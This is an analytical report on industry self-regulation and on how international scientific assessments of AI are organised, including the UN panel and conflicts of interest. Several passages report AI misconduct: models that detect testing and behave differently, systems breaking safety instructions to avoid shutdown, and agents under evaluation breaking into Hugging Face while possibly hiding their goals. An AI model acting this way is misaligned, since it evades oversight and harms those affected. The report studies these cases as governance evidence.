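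The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade, so members' progress alone could have made the programme look successful. After 1990, non-members' annual rate of improvement rose by about 10.8 percentage points, while members' rose by an estimated 1.7 points. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have done more to spur improvement among non-members, by drawing critics' attention to them.

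Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, names three obstacles that help explain such results. Bad companies may join to look respectable, which economists call adverse selection. Once inside, they may do less than they promised because nobody is checking, which is moral hazard. Other companies may stay out and still benefit from the industry's better reputation, which is free riding. Cunningham (1994), in *Policing Pollution*, identified collective action problems in Responsible Care before King and Lenox measured its effects.

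Their study has weaknesses. Members may have reported emissions more carefully than other companies, which would make them look dirtier, or they may already have made the easiest cuts. The statistical models also explained very little of the variation between companies. But a later study by Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger, covering 1988 to 2001, supported the criticism, estimating that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16 per cent compared with similar plants outside the programme.

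In a separate study, the same two economists estimated that Responsible Care reduced accidents at members' plants by roughly two-thirds. Both results could be right, because an explosion is expensive for the company and makes the whole industry look bad, whereas a few extra tonnes of routine emissions attract little attention.

### Outside certification

The association, by then called the American Chemistry Council, changed the programme after 2000. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), a council spokesman responded to the research by pointing to a new management system and a compulsory security programme that outsiders would verify. Members later had to hire independent auditors to certify their management systems. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King gave his research some of the credit for the reform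 and argued that effective programmes need impartial checks and some outside threat to discipline members.

Certification makes it harder for a company to join and do nothing. The trade journalist Nick Basta called the move to compulsory compliance and auditing "remarkable" for an industry programme that may have started as a defence against regulation. But auditors certify only that a company has a proper system for managing its risks, and a company with such a system can still set modest goals. Certification may therefore not have cut emissions.

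The public's role also shrank in 2000, when the association abolished a panel that had advised it on the public's behalf. One member, who wrote Gadfly's *Environmental Ethics* and served on the panel for its last seven years, concluded that self-regulation had been a partial success, but not nearly enough of one to replace government regulation.

### Screening orders for DNA

Gene synthesis companies make custom DNA that laboratories can order online. Most orders are for ordinary research, but someone might try to order genes from a dangerous pathogen. In 2009 five of the leading companies formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC) to apply a common protocol for screening orders.

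The members compare the full sequence of every synthetic gene with a database of regulated pathogens, according to Bionity's *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*. If a sequence causes concern, staff look into the customer, institution and intended use before deciding whether to make it.

The founders of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium said in *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol* that they held about 80 per cent of the world's gene synthesis capacity. The consortium had 23 members by 2022, but the Institute for Progress' *Preventing the Misuse of DNA Synthesis* still put its share of the industry at roughly 80 per cent. New companies seem to have entered the market about as fast as the consortium recruited them. *Competitive Compliance* (Hovde, Weathers and Franz, 2026) cites expert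 estimates that 20 per cent of orders go unscreened. Although this is consistent with the consortium's figure, the share of companies that have joined is a different measure from the share of orders screened.

Nobody outside the consortium checks its members' work either. Before joining, companies must show they can screen, but nobody retests them afterwards, according to EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022). This oversight is a little stricter than early Responsible Care and much weaker than INPO.

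Jason Gammack, who runs Ansa Biotechnologies, a DNA manufacturer that screens its orders, describes the incentive problem in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*. Screening costs money, delays some orders and sometimes means turning a customer away, and a company that skips it may get the sale. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2025* (2026), Emily Leproust, the head of Twist Bioscience, a larger manufacturer, says that most companies are "good actors" but that some are not. Both executives would gain from a law that imposed the same costs on everyone, though they may still be right about the incentive.

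Uncertainty about how much screening is enough makes the problem worse. Hovde and colleagues interviewed manufacturers and the scientists who buy from them, and nearly all called this uncertainty the biggest burden. A careful company cannot tell whether it is spending more than its competitors.

### The letter of June 2026

In early June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI set aside what Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) called "cutthroat competition" to ask Congress to make DNA synthesis screening compulsory. Leproust, Gammack and the chair of the IGSC's board also signed. The request, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026), asks that DNA companies and makers of synthesis machines screen both orders and customers. It also asks that DNA companies keep records so that investigators can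 trace a dangerous order to its source.

The signatories argue that AI may give more people the knowledge to make biological weapons, so controls on the materials matter more. They acknowledge that the evidence about present-day threats is "genuinely mixed", but say the case for screening does not depend on any particular view of AI. Estimates of how many people could engineer a pandemic virus vary. In January 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, put the number at about 100,000, while a report that two of its staff co-wrote the same month cited an estimate of 30,000.

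Exame (2026) argues that the letter is contradictory, because companies whose models might help someone make a weapon are asking the government to control the physical ingredients. The proposal could still be right, but the letter is weak evidence that AI companies would accept restraint themselves, since the cost of screening falls on another industry. The DNA executives were asking for rules on their own business, although they already follow most of those rules.

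Senator Tom Cotton introduced a bill in January 2026 that would direct the Commerce Department to require screening, according to National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). At present the government promotes screening mainly by telling scientists with federal grants to buy from companies that screen. That policy has been unsettled since a 2025 executive order called for new rules. Ram (2026) reported in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that a stricter federal standard was due on 13 October, but that the promised guidance on how to apply it had not appeared. Gammack also wants audits and penalties, because he thinks a regulation without them is only a voluntary guideline.

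### When a small number of companies helps

| | Nuclear power | Chemicals, 1989 to about 2000 | DNA synthesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks members | Teams that include competitors' or other utilities' staff | Members grade themselves | The consortium, on joining only |
| What a bad member risks | Shame before other executives, higher premiums, a report to the regulator | Gentle pressure; expulsion in theory | Its membership and reputation |
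| Government's role | Can close a plant | Enforced pollution laws, but not the code | Uses grant conditions; no general duty to screen |
| Result | Large improvement, of which INPO's share is uncertain | No measurable benefit for emissions; fewer accidents | Most large companies screen; an estimated fifth of orders go unchecked |

A company in a small industry gets back more of what it spends on the industry's reputation. Suppose a safety measure costs one company $1 million and saves the industry $10 million in expected losses, split equally among its companies. With five companies, each saves $2 million, so any of them would gain by paying for the measure alone. With 50 companies, each saves only $200,000, so none would pay for it alone.

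Yet the nuclear industry had dozens of utilities in 1979. They cooperated because each could lose its own plant to an accident, and that loss would be just as large however many companies shared the blame. The chemical industry's bad reputation was a milder threat. King and Lenox point out that a trade association can also protect a reputation by improving public relations, without reducing pollution.

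Companies also need to see what the others are doing. INPO's inspectors could watch a night shift at another utility's plant, but a DNA company cannot see which orders its competitors accept. Inspection is cheaper when there are few companies, but they still have to agree to it. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation probably needs penalties from "informed outsiders", who know enough to judge a company and have no stake in its success.

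The same few companies can use safety rules to keep others out of the market. Compliance often has a fixed cost, which a big company can bear more easily. A $1 million compliance department costs 0.1 per cent of revenue for a company with $1 billion in sales, but 10 per cent for one with $10 million. DuPont and its rivals in the chemical industry had similar reasons to care about which companies could afford to comply with the ozone rules.

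Hovde and colleagues argue that this is unlikely in DNA synthesis. About four companies dominate the bulk market, but their advantage comes from large-scale manufacturing, and dozens of smaller companies make specialised products. Free screening software is available, and regulators could require less paperwork from startups that already work closely with each customer. These are good answers for American startups if the standard stays simple and the big companies don't write it.

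These points are less convincing for foreign competitors, because the report also recommends compulsory screening as a way to help American companies compete with cheaper overseas suppliers. Only one Chinese company has declared that it meets the American government's voluntary standard. The law is meant to shut out suppliers that refuse to screen. Its fairness will depend on whether a Chinese company that does screen can pass the same audit as Twist and keep its American customers.

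## How are international scientific assessments of AI organised?

Two groups of scientists now report regularly to governments on AI. The British government commissioned the International AI Safety Report in 2023, and the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs the report and co-chairs the panel. Both are modelled partly on the IPCC, but governments do not approve the text of either group's reports, and no treaty requires anyone to act on the findings.

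### From a Canadian-French plan to the International AI Safety Report

In 2018 Emmanuel Macron, the French president, called for an equivalent of the IPCC for AI. That December Canada and France announced an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence and tried to bring in the rest of the G7, a group of rich democracies. The United States refused at first, because officials thought the panel would be bureaucratic and might slow innovation. By the time it agreed in 2020, the planned panel had become the Global Partnership on AI, which had 15 founding members and ran practical projects on subjects such as data governance and the future of work. The partnership published no regular assessment of the science, and China was not a member. In 2024 it merged with the AI programme of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries.

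The idea of an assessment returned in November 2023, at an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in England. Britain asked Bengio to lead a report on the risks of the most advanced systems, and about 30 countries, the European Union and the UN nominated experts to advise him. His team published an interim edition in May 2024, a first full edition in January 2025 and a second in February 2026. Because the field was changing too quickly for a yearly report, it also published two short "key updates" in 2025, on new capabilities in October and on safeguards in November.

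Independent researchers write the text, and staff at Britain's AI Security Institute organise the work. The government nominees comment on drafts but have no veto, whereas an IPCC delegate can hold up the summary until the writers change a sentence the delegate dislikes.

A narrow scope also helps the writers work quickly. They consider only general-purpose AI and concentrate on its risks, which they sort into deliberate misuse, malfunctions and the wider effects of mass adoption (The Standard, *AI outpaces regulation as risks grow, report warns*). At a public session on 20 February 2026, Bengio called the rapid rise of AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, a key emerging risk (Digital Watch, *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of*, 2026).

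More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers for the 2026 edition. China, India, Brazil and Kenya have taken part. Nominating an adviser does not commit a government to the findings, so it is weaker support than IPCC members give when they approve a summary. The United States backed the 2025 edition but not the 2026 edition, as Bengio confirmed to Time magazine. Its absence matters more than most countries' would, because it is home to most of the leading developers. The report did not need American approval, so Bengio's team could still publish it.

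### How the UN chose its 40 experts

The UN panel has a broader purpose. One UN count found that 118 countries, mostly poorer ones, were not engaged in the major discussions about governing AI. According to Minkara (2026), an advisory body appointed by the UN secretary-general spent almost a year mapping such discussions and concluded that they needed a common scientific basis. The General Assembly created the panel in resolution 79/325 on 26 August 2025. The resolution limits the panel to non-military uses of AI, so it cannot assess autonomous weapons.

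Governments disagreed about how much influence they should have over the panel. Tony Oweke, who negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries, writes for the Council on Foreign Relations that the bloc wanted governments to give the panel some administrative guidance and have more say in nominating experts. Richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. Negotiators settled on a vague resolution that did not specify how the panel would make its rules.

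At the IPCC, a plenary of member governments makes the rules, but the AI panel has no plenary. According to *Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*, Secretary-General António Guterres told the panel's members at their first meeting in March 2026 that they would establish their own working methods. The 40 members therefore decide for themselves which subjects to study and how to settle their disagreements.

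Guterres's staff and two UN agencies had drawn up the list of 40 from more than 2,600 candidates. The members come from 37 countries, with two each from the United States, China and Germany. All serve in a personal capacity until February 2029, including four who work mainly for big American technology companies. Bengio's co-chair is Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

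In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed the members of the UN's scientific panel on AI by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and the other 74 UN members abstained or did not vote. An American diplomat told the Assembly that the panel overreached the UN's mandate and that the UN should not dictate how countries govern AI. The objection misdescribes the panel, which can't dictate anything and is supposed to avoid recommending policies. It makes more sense as a worry about what the panel might lead to, since the IPCC's first report came two years before a climate treaty.

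Governments also wanted to limit the influence of the UN's own agencies, which compete for money and responsibility over AI. Oweke writes that member states did not want the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies to run the secretariat alone. The office now coordinates the secretariat, with staff from other agencies. The three people who help edit the panel's reports answer to the panel on content and to the United Nations University on administrative matters.

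The panel reports each year to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the same resolution created as a meeting of governments and other interested groups. Diplomats from El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired the first meeting, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The second will take place in New York in May 2027, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page. The Dialogue gives the scientists a fixed date and an audience, but it cannot impose obligations.

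### What the panel reported in July 2026

The members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI had about four months between their first meeting and the Geneva conference. They met once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online. They published a preliminary report on 1 July. A comprehensive report is due in 2027, according to the panel's press release (2026).

The main conclusion of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) was that AI is improving faster than anyone can measure or govern it. Its report gives the example of Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 questions chosen to be hard for general-purpose models, on which the best score rose from 8 to 45 per cent in 16 months. In one study, the length of the software tasks that leading systems could complete was doubling every four to seven months.

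Testing has become harder and is taking longer to catch up. Models may have been trained on the test answers, and some can detect when they are being tested and may behave differently. The panel found no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions, and growing evidence that some don't. In laboratory tests, systems have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down.

The panel was equally concerned about who controls the technology. In 2025 the United States had 75 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China had 15 per cent. Private companies produced 91 per cent of that year's notable models. Most governments therefore depend on systems they cannot build or inspect. Developers build and test models for only a small fraction of the more than 7,000 languages in use worldwide. In Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak, machine translation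 has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides".

The report also covers benefits. In one programme in India, AI helped to screen more than 600,000 people for an eye disease that can cause blindness. The programme worked because a network of clinics already existed to treat the people it identified. The panel found that elsewhere, too, AI did the most good where institutions and trained staff were already in place.

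The panel concluded that governments face an "evidence dilemma", because they may act on poor evidence if they act now and too late if they wait. The idea comes from the International AI Safety Report, which the panel cites for this and several other findings, so agreement between the two assessments does not amount to two independent confirmations.

### How the panel handles disagreement

The UN panel has a mandate to document both consensus and disagreement, and it does report disagreement between studies. For example, it says nobody can yet tell whether AI's effects on individual tasks will add up to faster growth for whole economies, because forecasters make different assumptions about adoption. It also compares an American study, which found a relative fall in employment of about 15 per cent among young workers in occupations exposed to AI, with Danish data showing almost no effect.

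The panel treats the second contrast as evidence that a country's institutions shape AI's effects. That may be right, but the American figure covers only workers aged 22 to 25, so part of the difference might come from which workers the researchers studied.

Disagreement among the panel's members is much harder to find in the report. It represents "a broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) object in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that this approach hides differences the panel was supposed to expose. They would expect 40 experts from many disciplines and regions to disagree.

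The executive summary supports their point. It warns that the gap between AI's capabilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", but gives no likelihood. If 20 members put the chance at 1 per cent and the other 20 put it at 30 per cent, all 40 could sign that sentence. The average of their estimates, 15.5 per cent, would match no member's view, and a minister reading the summary would not know that the experts were split. The IPCC's calibrated language would have required the members to debate a number or admit that they could not agree on one.

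Consensus also affected the panel's definition of AI, which describes AI systems as machine systems that "perceive, learn and act". *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (Salvaggio, 2026) argues that this wording leaves out the people who develop and train the systems, and that policies based on it will do the same. The definition does read that way, but the criticism is less convincing for the report as a whole, because the panel also states that private firms make the decisions about training data, safeguards and release, and that design and deployment decisions are the main causes of some harms.

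The haste also shows in smaller ways, such as a list of international forums that includes an "OECD–general purpose AI partnership", presumably the Global Partnership on AI. An outside reviewer would probably have caught the mistake. The panel plans to consult outside experts more widely for its later reports.

### The Hugging Face brief

Two weeks after the preliminary report came out, an incident tested how quickly the panel could respond to new evidence. On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, disclosed that someone had broken into its systems. The intruders turned out to be AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating. METR, a non-profit group that tests AI models, published an independent investigation of the incident on 26 August. The UN panel released its own brief on 21 September, 67 days after the disclosure and 26 days after METR's report. By comparison, the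 IPCC took two and a half years to produce its special report on 1.5°C, from agreeing to write it in April 2016 to publishing it in October 2018.

The panel concluded that stopping the agents this time did not guarantee that people could keep control of more capable ones. Bengio said that a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had now occurred together outside a laboratory. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a brief by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, does not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when it might happen, according to its web page. The brief makes no recommendations, but reviews methods from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity that governments could consider.

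The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) gives two explanations of what went wrong. The "default interpretation" is that people neglected basic cybersecurity. The more worrying one is that current training methods can produce agents that adopt their own goals and hide what they do. Better security would address the first problem, but if the second explanation is right, any security measure might fail against an agent that understands it. The release also claims that the traditional model of safeguarding is "unravelling". One incident is not enough evidence for that claim, even if wider research points the same way.

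The panel worked fast enough to have the brief ready when world leaders gathered in New York for the General Assembly, so the brief was relevant in the sense that Cash and colleagues meant. But the panel relied on the two companies' disclosures, METR's report and earlier research rather than investigating anything itself, and it could not have written much if OpenAI and Hugging Face had kept quiet. It also published the brief as an "advance unedited version", and Oweke notes that thematic briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than annual reports. An error like the IPCC's about Himalayan glaciers could easily get into a document prepared in four weeks.

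### How the two bodies compare with the IPCC

| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN panel on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the questions | Governments, which approve each report's outline | The chair and writers, within a scope that Britain and its partners set | The members, within the resolution's non-military scope |
| Who approves the text | Governments, line by line for the summary | The chair and writers, after comments from government nominees | The members, by broad consensus |
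| Length of the cycle | Six to seven years | About a year, with shorter updates | A year, with briefs in between |
| Conflict-of-interest rules | A formal policy since 2011 | Left to the chair and secretariat | A promise to take no outside instructions, plus general UN rules for experts |
| Treaty link | Informs the UN climate talks; Kyoto required its methods | None; the writers present it at AI summits | None; it informs the Global Dialogue |

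The UN panel's arrangements for conflicts of interest are weak for a body whose main appeal is its independence. Its July report named its donors, the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic fund. But as Tucker and colleagues observe, it gave no amounts or conditions, and no declarations of the members' own interests. They add that this is not evidence that anyone has captured the panel. In September, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the UN had acknowledged conflicts, following an investigation into the panel's links with donors who had also financed AI companies. The IPCC adopted a conflict-of-interest policy only after the scandals of 2010, and the AI panel could avoid repeating that experience by publishing its members' interests now.

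### What happens to the findings?

The AI panel's lack of a link to a treaty may matter more than any of its internal rules, because no government has to decide anything when the panel reports. The ozone scientists also write their own summary, but the Montreal Protocol's regular reviews give governments an occasion to act on it.

Some governments want to change this. On 21 September, the day of the Hugging Face brief, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must remain under human control. The brief can't have prompted the declaration, because diplomats must have negotiated it beforehand. dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* reports that the countries asked UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, support verification and bring states together when AI crosses certain capability thresholds. An assessment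 body could help judge when a system had crossed a threshold.

President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI, as quoted in the Center for AI Safety's *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI*. But that month he and Xi Jinping agreed to a bilateral dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to a communication channel for incidents. China's ambassador to the UN called for more cooperation and criticised countries that form cliques in technology.

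In late November the UN and Barbados held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. Goldberg's *Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation on AI Safety* explains that the organisers did not intend to negotiate formal rules. In the same interview, UN technology envoy Amandeep Singh Gill said that 135 countries had mentioned AI in their speeches to the General Assembly in September, up from about 50 the year before. At the summit, however, Guterres asked governments to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year, "backed by independent and credible oversight", according to Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*.

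If governments agreed to such a framework, they could give the panel's reports a formal role, for example by promising to review their safety rules after each one. But if the United States did not join, the rules would bind the companies that build most of the leading models only where those companies sell to countries that had joined.

### Should governments approve the text?

The main argument for government approval is that governments can't easily disown a text their delegates accepted. This matters most for governments that distrust the authors. The United States rejected the UN panel from the beginning and can ignore its findings without contradicting anything American officials have agreed to. Developing countries want influence for a different reason, since experts from rich countries might otherwise choose questions that matter mainly to rich countries. Oweke argues that scientists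 who work in complete isolation from governments risk becoming irrelevant to them.

Line-by-line approval is fairly quick, although the usual objection to it is that it takes too long. Delegates approved the IPCC's 2021 summary in 12 days, while writing and reviewing the drafts takes years. An annual AI report could in principle have a two-week approval session.

Vetoes are a bigger problem, as the deadlock over the IPCC's timetable shows. A government that voted against creating the AI panel would have little reason to approve its report. Others might delete findings that reflected badly on their companies or their use of AI for surveillance. They might also remove the panel's figures on which countries hold the computing power, which resemble the country data that delegates removed from the IPCC summary in Berlin.

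For AI, the case against government approval is therefore stronger, at least while the most important government opposes the exercise. A compromise, which neither AI body has fully adopted, is to let governments comment on drafts and publish every comment with a reply, as the IPCC does for its chapters. Readers could then judge whether the scientists had answered each government. This would give the UN panel some of the legitimacy it lacks with governments, without giving them a veto.

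### One body or several?

In a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank in Washington, Hadrien Pouget, Claire Dennis and colleagues argued that no single process could do everything governments wanted from an assessment of AI, and proposed two. The UN would lead a broad assessment of AI's effects, in which every country could take part. Independent scientists would continue the narrower report on the risks of advanced AI that had begun at Bletchley. They could go into more technical depth because they needed less political agreement.

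Governments have ended up with something close to this. The UN panel's report covers seven areas, including agriculture, culture and child safety, while Bengio's other report covers only the risks of general-purpose systems. Having two bodies also means that if a hostile government cut off funding for one or blocked its work, the other could continue.

A single body would also have advantages. It would require less time from the limited number of experts, and governments could not choose whichever report suited them. If two panels described the same evidence differently, they might confuse officials who lack the training to understand why. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI complains that governance is fragmented, and lists more than a dozen summits, conferences, standards bodies and networks that already discuss AI.

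Having several bodies is most useful when they can catch each other's mistakes. They are currently poorly placed to do so, since Bengio leads one and co-leads the other, the UN panel, which relies on the first body's report for some of its central claims. Those claims may still be right, but if Bengio overestimates the danger of losing control of AI, as some other AI researchers believe, both assessments could overstate it. Different leadership would be a simple improvement, and cheaper than creating a third body.

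### A research conference instead of the UN

Rishi Bommasani, the American researcher who credited the IPCC with the climate treaties, has proposed a third body because he thinks existing assessments bring evidence together but do not establish what scientists as a group agree on. He wants NeurIPS, the largest annual machine learning conference, to do so, beginning with small pilot projects that copy parts of the IPCC's method.

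NeurIPS has some advantages. Thousands of people who understand the technology already submit work to it and review one another's papers, and no government can veto what it publishes. A UN panel of forty members, however well chosen, can't represent the range of opinion in such a large field. Bommasani expects people to object that AI researchers disagree too much to reach a consensus. He replies that climate scientists also had to work towards one, and the changes in the IPCC's statements about human influence on the climate support this.

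The comparison with climate science is weaker than it looks, because climate scientists had more than a century of measurements and a physical theory to test against them. Researchers who disagree about whether future AI agents will escape control are often arguing about systems that nobody has built. A vote could show how opinion is divided, which would be useful even if it brought the two sides no closer. If NeurIPS asked its members to put a probability on a few precise statements and published the full distribution of answers, governments would see the disagreement hidden by the UN panel's broad consensus.

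NeurIPS would have less legitimacy than the UN panel. Governments did not appoint it, and many countries in the UN process have few researchers who attend. Experts in machine learning also have no special knowledge of labour markets or child safety, which take up much of the UN panel's report. A large share of attendees work, or hope to work, for the companies whose products they would be judging.

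## Can an assessment be independent when companies hold the evidence?

Climate scientists can check one another's work because the main measurements are public. Governments run most of the weather stations, ocean buoys and satellites, and anyone can download the records. In 2010 Richard Muller, a Berkeley physicist who doubted the existing temperature records, began rebuilding them from the raw data, partly with money from a foundation of the industrialist Charles Koch. By late 2011 his team had found about as much warming as the existing records showed.

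Scientists at the oil company Exxon projected global warming quite accurately from the late 1970s, while the company publicly cast doubt on such projections. Its public statements may have delayed action, but they couldn't stop other scientists from reaching the same conclusions, because those scientists could study the atmosphere themselves.

People who assess AI are in a weaker position because private companies own the products they study and may not have released the most capable ones. Outsiders can test a public chatbot, but they usually can't see its training data or the versions that staff use internally. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal evaluation, and the public learned of it because the victim was another company. Models with downloadable weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) are easier to study, though their developers also often keep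 the training data private.

### How concentrated is AI development?

Companies have come to dominate the field. In *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (2023), Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson found that industry built 11 per cent of the largest AI models in 2010 and 96 per cent in 2021. About 21 per cent of new AI PhDs took jobs in industry in 2004, compared with almost 70 per cent in 2020. The share of papers at leading AI conferences with at least one industry co-author rose from 22 per cent in 2000 to 38 per cent in 2020. In 2021 companies worldwide spent more than $340 billion on AI, while non-defence US government agencies budgeted $1.5 billion.

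The figures for 2025 from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI show a similar pattern.

| 2025 | United States | China | Rest of the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters | 75 per cent | 15 per cent | 10 per cent |
| Notable AI models | 59 | 35 | 13 |

China's share of notable models, about a third, was more than twice its share of computing power. Companies built all but about ten of the 107 models.

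A few companies also dominate each step of the supply chain. ASML in the Netherlands makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures the leading chips, and Nvidia in the United States designs most AI chips. Each has at least 80 per cent of its market. The three largest sellers of access to AI models have more than 60 per cent of that market.

### Choosing which results to publish

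A company can mislead an assessor without publishing anything false. Suppose it runs ten safety tests, three of which give worrying results, and publishes only the other seven. An assessor who reviews the published results will count no failures in seven tests, when there were actually three in ten. Drug trials had the same problem, so medical journals and governments began requiring researchers to register trials before starting them, so that others could notice when results were missing. AI developers have no comparable duty to register their tests.

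The developers also design many of the tests. The UN panel warns that without independent testing like that for medicines and aircraft, assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill". But Tucker and colleagues point out that the panel's own claims about AI's capabilities rely heavily on evidence from developers and groups close to them, and that the panel does not explain how it corrects for this.

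The panel could hardly leave out the companies' evidence, because it would then have little to say about the strongest models. But it could state who ran each test and whether anyone outside the company had repeated it. A minister could then see which conclusions would no longer hold if a company had reported its results selectively.

Companies also influence which subjects are studied. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that industry funding draws AI research towards commercial applications and away from effects on society. An assessment body that only reviews existing studies will inherit those gaps, even if its members are independent.

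### Company employees on the UN panel

Four of the UN panel's forty members work mainly for large American technology companies, although governments widely agreed that the panel should be independent of such companies. When Guterres announced the members, he called the panel "the first global, fully independent scientific body" of its kind, according to CTV News' *Filipina Nobel laureate, Canadian tech pioneer named to UN's AI panel*.

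The United Nations' *Panel Members* lists Girmaw Abebe Tadesse, who leads a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya; Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind; Maximilian Nickel of Meta; and Silvio Savarese, Salesforce's chief scientist and a Stanford professor. Other members have ties to companies outside the United States. Román Orús co-founded the Spanish company Multiverse Computing, and Andrei Neznamov is a managing director at Sberbank, a Russian state-owned bank that develops AI. According to the United Nations, Ukraine's delegate told the General Assembly that the Russian nominee's links to such institutions raised "serious concerns regarding a potential conflict of interest".

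The best argument for including company scientists is that they know how people build AI systems and how tests go wrong. Excluding them would also rule out much of the field, because so many researchers now work in industry. The ozone treaty's technology panel relied on company engineers for similar reasons.

That argument is weaker for the AI panel than it looks. None of the panel's members comes from OpenAI or Anthropic, and employees of a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models) can't normally reveal its secrets to a UN panel. They contribute their judgement, but a former employee could often do that too.

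Their employers might also punish them for an unwelcome finding. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that some of the companies have been accused of suppressing their own staff's research. In the best-known case, Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team, left in 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. She said Google had fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation.

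The four company employees among the panel's forty members can't control its conclusions, but they could soften a sentence because the panel works by broad consensus. On balance, it seems reasonable to include a few, provided that readers know their interests and that they don't write about their employers' products.

### What the panel discloses about its members

The panel's disclosure rules are better than its practice so far suggests. A June draft (United Nations, 2025) only encouraged candidates to declare conflicts of interest. The final resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), requires candidates to declare financial, professional and personal interests, and to keep doing so if appointed. It also allows no more than two members from the same organisation. However, it does not require the UN to publish the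 declarations, and does not specify who should act on them.

Other bodies handle conflicts of interest in different ways. Tucker and colleagues report that the European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database. The World Health Organization discloses members' interests before meetings and in reports. The IPCC keeps individual declarations confidential, but a standing committee reviews them. Tucker and colleagues want the AI panel to publish itemised declarations and set up a committee with rules for recusal. Under such rules, Nickel might contribute to a chapter on jobs but stay out of one on models with downloadable weights, because Meta has released such models for years.

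Published declarations of interest would let readers check which members own shares in a company or take its money. They would not show whether a professor hopes to work for that company later, a fairly common hope in this field. Even forty members with no conflicts would depend on what the developers disclosed.

### What happened when companies walked out

One international assessment of agriculture lost its industry participants. The International Assessment of Agricultural Knowledge, Science and Technology for Development (IAASTD), which the World Bank helped start in 2002, brought together about 400 experts to study how farming could reduce hunger and poverty without ruining the environment. Its organisers gave companies seats on the governing bureau alongside governments, farmers and environmental groups.

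By January 2008 Monsanto and Syngenta, which sold genetically modified seeds and pesticides, had withdrawn from the assessment. The industry complained that the drafts were biased against genetically modified crops and left out its views. A *Nature* editorial criticised the companies for leaving. That April almost 60 governments approved the report in Johannesburg, but the United States, Canada and Australia did not fully endorse it. The report described the evidence on genetically modified crops as mixed, with higher yields in some places and lower yields in others.

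By walking out, the companies gave up their chance to correct the text and let people who disliked the report dismiss it as the work of one camp. It is hard to say how much this reduced the report's influence, since the American government might have objected anyway. The assessment survived because universities and public institutes could study crops without Monsanto's help. But they were not fully independent of the industry. Twenty-six American insect scientists complained to the EPA in 2009 that seed companies' licences kept them from doing some research on modified crops.

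A walkout by AI developers would do more damage, because they could take much of the evidence with them. Even without an open threat, an assessor who needs a company's cooperation next year has a reason to soften criticism of it this year. Excluding the companies from the writing would therefore not make an assessment independent unless the assessors also had access to some evidence that the companies could not take away.

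### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a frontier developer with nearly the same access as an employee. Amodei proposed such evaluators in September 2026 as the first step towards slowing AI development, and Altman promised that OpenAI would admit them too.

Until recently, outsiders usually tested a finished model shortly before its release. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by Apollo Research, an organisation that studies AI deception, explains why this misses a lot. A model may do harm inside the company long before its release. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every internal use of a model, which nobody can learn by testing the model alone.

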